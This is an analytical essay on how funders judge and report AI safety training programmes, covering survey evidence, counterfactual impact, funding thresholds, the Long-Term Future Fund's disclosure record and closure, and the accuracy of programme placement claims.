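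Individual stories suggest the same. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance, and says a call with 80,000 Hours made him less of a perfectionist about trying safety work. Marius Hobbhahn says a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund left him with "no excuse" not to do safety research. The grantmaker admits choosing these people partly because they were successful.

The survey is decent evidence that deliberate efforts influence career choices, but weaker evidence of how many people the programmes added. This is because respondents judged their own influences and knew that a major funder was asking, and some came from organisations that do this kind of work. The grantmaker acknowledges all of these problems and says the team tries to correct for them.

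The survey's sampling is a bigger problem for anyone deciding how much to spend. The team surveyed people in the field and people likely to enter it, so it missed most of those who took part in the same programmes and then did something else. If the 82 people who named a university group were the only successes, the survey result would be 25% whether the groups had 800 members or 8,000, but each success would have cost ten times as much with 8,000.

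Several programmes can also take credit for the same person. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits Harvard's student group and says its encouragement made him much more likely to attend an interpretability bootcamp. He also mentions visits to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. He could truthfully name all three among his top four influences. Some respondents would have entered the field without any help, but later. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving says a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner, but he would probably have entered AI governance anyway.

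Even if the survey's results are right, they give little support to research training. Only six respondents, 2%, named MATS, and five named the online AI safety course that BlueDot grew out of. This is partly because MATS was new and the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. But most of the projects the grantmaker is now keenest to see aren't research training either. They include videos and writing for new audiences, student retreats, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and programmes for mid-career professionals. One can accept Coefficient Giving's argument and still think there are enough fellowships for junior researchers.

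The multiplier depends as much on whether recruits displace equally good people as on how many people a programme persuades. Suppose someone gives up a year of research to run a programme for 20 people, and it persuades one of them to spend ten years in the field. If no equally good person would have filled the recruit's job, the field gains ten years of research for the one it lost. If there is a 90% chance that someone equally good would have filled it, the expected gain is one year, and the organiser might as well have stayed in research, even before counting the programme's budget. The multiplier is therefore a strong argument for spending more when there are plenty of open jobs, but in a crowded part of the field a programme may not be worth its budget and the organiser's time.

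Readers also disagreed about whether new recruits would arrive in time. One guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the coming year will never do research as well as AI systems. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and much more comes from helping people understand the risks. The grantmaker has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved. That is a good reply for recruits who are nearly ready, but less convincing for someone who still needs a five-year PhD.

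### Signals to set in advance

A funder will find it easier to stop if it decides beforehand which results would change its mind. Otherwise, it can use almost any result to justify another cohort, taking unemployment among alumni as a sign that they need more training and employment as a sign that training works. The thresholds in the table are invented, and a funder would set its own for each kind of trainee.

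| Signal | Cut | Hold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor places empty for lack of good applicants | under 2% | 2–10% | over 10% |
| Job-seeking alumni in a safety post after a year | under 40% | 40–70% | over 70% |
| Employers who say the runner-up was as good | over 70% | 40–70% | under 40% |
| Cost per added research year, compared with the best other grant | much higher | similar | much lower |

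Conflicts between the signals can help identify what is wrong with a programme. If mentor places are empty while alumni can't find jobs, adding trainees won't help, because the programme is probably selecting the wrong people or teaching them things employers don't want. If alumni all find jobs but employers say the runners-up were just as good, the programme may be helping its alumni get jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have got.

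The thresholds need wide gaps between them because cohorts are small. If 60 of 100 job-seeking alumni have a post, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 50 to 70%. If 18 of 30 do, it is roughly 42 to 78%, which covers most of the "hold" band and part of "raise". A funder should therefore wait until two cohorts fall in the same band, then change its intake by perhaps a fifth at a time.

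If funding stops completely, a programme can be hard to restart once its organisers have moved on. AI Safety Camp's organisers warned of this while running its ninth edition unpaid, which they said they couldn't afford to do again. They needed $28,000 to run even a minimal version the following year. The camp survived and has now run 11 editions. For the 12th, its organisers asked for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs, and up to $180,000 if donors also wanted them to plan further ahead and hire another organiser.

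Suppose a funder wants to pause a programme of this size for two years. Keeping it open at a minimal size would cost about $252,000. If rebuilding it from nothing would cost an extra $500,000 (another invented figure), keeping it open is cheaper on average when the chance that the funder will want it back is above about 50%. The threshold is actually lower, because even a minimal programme trains some people. The calculation assumes that the programme is good enough to be worth rebuilding.

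PhD fellowships are slower to cut. A funder supporting five classes of ten students, at $50,000 per student per year, spends $2.5 million a year. If it stops admitting students, it still owes $2 million the next year and $500,000 in the fourth year. So it would have to decide years before it wanted the savings, when it knew much less about how many researchers the field would need.

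## What donors should be told

A funder also has to explain its results to its donors. This matters most for funds that collect from the public, because somebody who gives $100 can't phone the grantmakers and has to rely on the website. The Long-Term Future Fund collected from the public from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. For years its managers, donors and critics argued in public about how to describe those grants.

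### Donors who didn't expect AI

In an online question session that the Long-Term Future Fund held in December 2020, one manager said the fund's biggest mistake was unclear messaging. In a recent survey, donors had been disappointed that the fund wasn't paying for work on climate change, and some were surprised by how many grants went to AI. The fund had since edited its page, and staff had emailed the donors who cared about climate change to suggest another fund.

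A critic replied that the page was still very unclear. In its first sentence, the fund promised to address global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". Readers had to read about 1,500 more words to learn that the fund had prioritized AI and expected to continue. The critic sorted the past grants by subject and found that AI had received more than half of the money, about 19 times as much as pandemics. Pandemic work had received five grants totaling $114,000, less than forecasting or rationality training. By the critic's count, Open Philanthropy spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar it spent on biosecurity.

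The head of EA Funds answered that the page had to attract applicants as well as inform donors. Few people applied for money to prevent pandemics, and even fewer might apply if the page stopped mentioning that work. The manager added that the first sentence was a better guide to what could happen next, since one outstanding biosecurity proposal might take most of a round's money. The critic thought it mattered more not to misinform donors, and suggested two replacement sentences that mentioned both the focus on AI and the openness to other work.

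The critic was right. Donors need to know where the money has gone and where it might go, and two sentences can cover both. The manager considered publishing the share of grants in each area but worried the figures would be hard to keep up to date.

### The figures a year later

This worry was reasonable. In December 2021, the reviewer who had scanned the PhD fellows' papers found that the fund's website gave a total for payouts "to date" that was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth about $3.5 million. Those grants made up roughly 70% of the fund's 2021 grant money, which the reviewer put at about $4.96 million. The site also left out the temporary managers who had helped choose grants that year.

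The reviewer liked the fund's choices much better than its disclosure. 85% of the money went to grants that the reviewer would also have made, and none of the grants looked significantly harmful. When the reviewer asked AI safety organisations which other organisation they would most like to see funded, the fund came first by a wide margin. Nuño Sempere, an outside evaluator, had looked into the outcomes of the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants, and the reviewer read his results as generally quite positive. But unlike ordinary donors, the reviewer knew two of the managers reasonably well and had seen unpublished drafts about recent grants.

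The reviewer was generally sceptical of paying people to "level up" their skills, and two of the year's largest grants, at $250,000 each, paid for PhDs. The reviewer also thought donors give to a fund like this to reach small projects they couldn't find themselves. Donors can judge large, well-known organisations without help, so in the reviewer's view they have to treat the fund's grants to those organisations as a mild "tax".

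Most donors couldn't find a PhD student to fund on their own. But $250,000 is about six times the fund's average grant, and a donor who imagined paying for a few months' work on an unusual project might not have expected to fund five years of study. Some donors will think a PhD is the best grant on the list, while others will share the reviewer's doubts. Before they give, both need to know how much of the fund's money goes to training.

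The reviewer also objected to anonymous grants. The fund had made one in 2020, worth about 3% of that year's total, and then began to let people apply on condition of anonymity. The reviewer could see why this might attract good applicants, but pointed out that donors can't check a grant if they don't know who received it.

### Fuller reports, and then a gap

The fund's later reports were much better. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 327 grants over 16 months. It reported that the fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022, and would have turned down 28% of its earlier grants from that year under the new standard. The fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending. It had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met the standard, and expected to make several of them if it raised enough. Donors could therefore see fairly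 precisely what more money would fund.

Some of the managers' notes were unusually frank. One manager recommended $200,000 for Manifold, a start-up that runs prediction markets with play money, and wrote a year later that he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value. Another strongly disagreed with the direction of one researcher's work, but wrote that the fund's grants to that researcher were probably among its best in recent years.

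The report also had weaknesses. Donors waited about a year and a half to read about grants from January 2022. The top of the page gives a total of $12.6 million, but a few lines below it lists $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid out. The fund published no reports on grants to 52 grantees, totaling $1.41 million, because the grantees asked it not to.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported on another 141 grants. They warned donors that the grants they described in detail were probably unlike the average grant and certainly unlike the marginal one. To show donors what marginal grants looked like, they recommended an earlier post describing imaginary applications that the fund would narrowly have rejected. The fund had since lowered its standard a little, so donors could now read these as applications it would narrowly accept. Such examples are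 a good way to explain marginal returns to someone new to the term.

That seems to have been the last report of its kind. In 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for donors and applicants, noted that the fund hadn't posted one "in a long time". The Animal Welfare Fund, which EA Funds also runs, published a report on the second half of 2025, so the parent organisation can't be the whole explanation for the lack of reports. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund could still look up its public grants in a database. But for more than two years they seem not to have been told how many applications it rejected, how much went to private grants or what their next donation would pay for.

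*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced in August 2026 that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund were leaving. They closed the fund rather than hand its name to a new team, because donors had trusted particular people's judgement and a new team hadn't yet earned that trust. The old managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, and about $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. This respects what donors thought they were paying for, although the announcement explains the split twice and one version still has a placeholder for the new fund's name. A reader also pointed out that in a field this small, grantmakers will often know the recipients.

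The successor fund's name, Transformative AI Fund, should at least keep donors from being surprised again that their money goes to AI. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, and will include private grants in the totals. It tells donors that most grants will return little or nothing, and that anyone who dislikes this may have a good reason not to give. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the new fund but doesn't recommend it, because Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated it yet. The fund's donation page, *Transformative AI Fund*, mentions training alongside research, policy work and new organisations. The quarterly reports would be a good place to show how much each receives.

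### What training programmes claim

Donors who give directly to a training programme often have only one percentage to judge it by. The auditor who reviewed 17 programmes found the most impressive figures in recruitment posts and donation appeals, sometimes from organisations that had never published an impact report.

LASR Labs, for example, told applicants for its winter 2027 cohort that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure in its call for summer 2026 and in an earlier call, which named the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among the employers. Either the rate has hardly changed as new cohorts finished, or nobody has recalculated it.

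LASR doesn't say how many alumni the 90% is based on or how it found out what they were doing. If it relied on a survey that many alumni didn't answer, the true share could be much lower, as with MATS's alumni survey. "Gone on to work" could also include somebody who took a short contract and left, and a job at Open Philanthropy probably means making grants, not doing research. LASR also says it suits people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so many of its participants must have chosen the field before they applied.

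In LASR's defence, it wrote these posts for applicants, who mainly want to know where participants end up, whereas a donor wants to know how many of them would have ended up there without LASR.

Talos, a fellowship in European AI policy, told donors that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) had succeeded. Including the fraction is better than giving only the percentage, because donors can see that the claim rests on 83 people and that 25 of them don't count as successes. But the auditor found no retrospective or impact report from Talos. Other programmes may also be counting some of the same people. In the collection of alumni profiles from nine fellowships, 20 of the 62 Talos alumni had done another fellowship, as had about a fifth of all the alumni.

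BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". According to the auditor, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the figure covers or explain the method. The figure may also leave out people who dropped out. If 1,000 people start a course, 600 finish and 150 find such a role, the rate is 25% of graduates but only 15% of the people whose places the donors paid for. BlueDot has reported more fully before. Its report on the 2022 course gave the number of people admitted and the number already working on safety.

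Large donors don't always insist on detailed evidence. According to the auditor, Kairos, an organisation that supports new people entering AI safety, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people. Its donors may have seen other evidence in private, as large donors often can.

### One main donor or thousands

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and they can question its staff directly. A participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session described how grants were approved when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy. Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, had to support the grants made with half of a grantmaker's budget. Another 40% could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and the grantmaker could spend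 up to 10% freely. Small donors to a public fund have no such control, so they depend on what the fund publishes.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tells the public fairly little about individual grants. Its *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 to help people move into full-time AI safety careers. It doesn't mention how many fellows the money would pay for or how many would have to find jobs for the grant to count as a success.

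Readers of the 17-programme audit disagreed about Coefficient Giving's unpublished studies of MATS. A member of MATS's leadership argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the field's best evaluators, so its internal work might be better than an outsider's. A critic answered that choosing between grants is a different skill from measuring what a grant achieved. The MATS leader then agreed that a capable independent team would be best, but thought one would be very hard to hire. Another reader, who hoped to pay for more evaluation, wanted Coefficient Giving to publish even its rough estimates for grants above $10 million.

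If Coefficient Giving published exactly how it scores applicants, they could write their applications to fit. This is a good reason to keep the scoring method private, but a much weaker one for withholding the results of a finished grant, such as how many alumni were working in the field and how many would have been there anyway. Coefficient Giving owes strangers less of an account than it owes Tuna and Moskovitz, but that difference is shrinking because it is now looking for more donors and other people may treat its grants as recommendations.

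Longview Philanthropy has a public fund and a private one. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* points readers to an annual report on the six grants the public fund made in 2025. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* describes the private fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview offers that fund's report to potential donors who are considering giving more than $100,000.

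### The legal minimum

The law requires far less than a full account. In the UK, the Code of Fundraising Practice forbids charities to mislead donors by making false claims, exaggerating or leaving things out, and says they should have evidence for their claims. In the US, state attorneys general can take a charity to court over a deceptive appeal. In a 2003 case about telemarketers in Illinois, the Supreme Court confirmed that the right to free speech doesn't protect fundraisers who deliberately deceive donors about where their money will go. In both countries, a charity that accepts a gift for a particular purpose generally has to spend it on that purpose.

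These rules mainly prevent lies and misuse. A fund that promises to reduce global catastrophic risks could probably spend all its money on PhD students without breaking the rules, as long as it sincerely believed the students would help. A programme that reports a true but uninformative placement rate is also unlikely to face legal action.

### What an accurate account contains

A useful report gives donors seven pieces of information. Without them, a reader will probably assume something more flattering.

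| What to report | What donors may assume without it |
|---|---|
| Spending on training, research and running costs, shown separately | All the money paid for research |
| What the money bought | Every grant brought in a new person |
| How many people the programme counted, and how many answered | The percentage covers everyone |
| What would probably have happened anyway | Nobody would have entered the field without help |
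| When results are due | Early results are final |
| What the next dollar would fund | The next grant will be like the best past one |
| What failed | Nothing did |

An invented charity can show how much difference this makes. It has paid for 20 PhD students, and it could truthfully write to its donors like this:

> Your gifts are helping to train the next generation of AI safety researchers. Since 2020 you have given $5 million, and our students at leading universities have published 42 papers. In our latest survey, 71% were working to keep AI safe. A gift of $150,000 supports one more young scientist.

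The same charity could write this instead:

> Between 2020 and 2025 we spent $5 million: $3 million on 20 PhD students, $1.5 million on research in university labs, and $500,000 on running costs. Eight students have graduated, nine are still studying, and three left without a degree. We wrote to all 20 this spring, and 14 replied. From their answers and an online search, we know that 11 do AI safety research and seven don't, but we couldn't trace the other two. Eight of the 11 were already doing safety research when they applied, so our best guess is that the grants brought in about three people. The students have published 42 papers, 15 of them on AI safety. Two of the three who left had no supervisor for safety work. We should have checked this, and we now ask for a letter from the supervisor before making a grant. The last students should graduate by 2029, and we will report again in 2028.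 The next $150,000 would pay for a student who would otherwise have to work on her supervisor's robotics project. After her, everyone on our list already has funding to work on safety.

Every number in the first letter is correct. The 71% is ten of the 14 students who replied, but the share among all 20 students is between 55% and 65%. The $5 million includes the lab grants, and 27 of the 42 papers are about something else. The $150,000 is the average cost of supporting a student, which a donor could easily mistake for the cost of adding a researcher to the field. If the grants brought three people into the field, they cost about $1 million per person, before running costs.

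The estimate of three could be too high, because one of the three might have moved to safety without the grant, or too low, because one of the eight might have given up safety work for lack of money. The charity could improve the estimate by checking what became of the applicants it narrowly rejected, but even a rough guess is more useful to a donor than the 71%. Some donors will still be happy to pay $1 million for another safety researcher.

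The second letter is much longer, and few people read long letters from charities. The charity could put the main point in one sentence: "We paid for 20 PhD students, and we think about three of them wouldn't otherwise be doing AI safety research." It could then link to the rest.

### Small grants, private grantees and expected failures

A fund that makes many small grants can't study each one closely. The manager in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session said that grantees had to report how they spent the money, and that the fund reviewed past work in detail when someone reapplied. Any further review would have to be limited to some of the grants. He would choose grants the managers could learn from, such as those they had disagreed about, and grants that donors had found controversial.

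This is a sensible way to learn, but it can't show donors how the average grant turned out. The fund would need a random sample for that. If a reviewer spent five hours on each of 80 grants at $100 an hour (invented figures), the review would cost $40,000, about 0.1% of everything the fund granted. If half of the sampled grants had succeeded, the 95% interval for the whole fund's success rate would be roughly 39 to 61%. A random sample would probably miss the few best grants, so the fund should describe those separately and say that it picked them for their success.

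Forecasts can also take a long time to write. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, said a useful set for his own organisation took him at least five to ten hours. Someone in the discussion suggested a quicker method, in which the managers would predict, on a scale of one to ten, how excited a trusted outsider would be about a grant a year later. The managers already scored every application from −5 to +5, so they could also have published how the grants they scored highest turned out.

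Privacy is a harder problem. In the period that Zhang and colleagues covered, 25 grantees asked the fund to leave out their names and 13 asked for no public report. Together they made up 27% of grantees and received about a quarter of the money. Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants because he suspected that some people asked for anonymity only to avoid the annoyance of a public funding source. Another manager disagreed. Some people have better reasons for asking, such as a personal difficulty or research that could help somebody build a weapon.

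Reporting failures raises a similar problem. The head of EA Funds thought some of the April 2019 grants had been poor, but wouldn't name them in case he harmed the recipients. Naming a student who has left a PhD, for example, could hurt their chances with future employers. The invented charity avoided this by reporting that three of its 20 students had left, without naming anyone. But totals don't protect people in very small groups. If a fund made only one PhD grant in a quarter, the total for PhD grants would reveal that student's funding, so the fund should combine several quarters or categories.

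Some funders also expect most of their grants to fail and hope that a few great successes will make up for the rest, so a long list of failures doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Habryka thought the pressure to make less risky grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and more detailed reporting could add to that pressure. The manager who had complained about unclear messaging thought accountability usually makes organisations work better. He suggested splitting the fund in two, so that donors could choose between safer grants with clear explanations and grants that relied more on trust in the managers.

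Donors can accept a high failure rate if they know about it in advance. But the fund also has to say how many successes it expects, and by when, or no result could count against it. Suppose it expects one grant in 20 to be a great success. If that estimate is right, there is still a 36% chance that none of the first 20 will be, so donors shouldn't worry much if they see none. The chance of no great success in 60 grants is only about 5%. If that happens, and all 60 have had enough time to produce results, donors would have good reason to doubt the fund's judgement.
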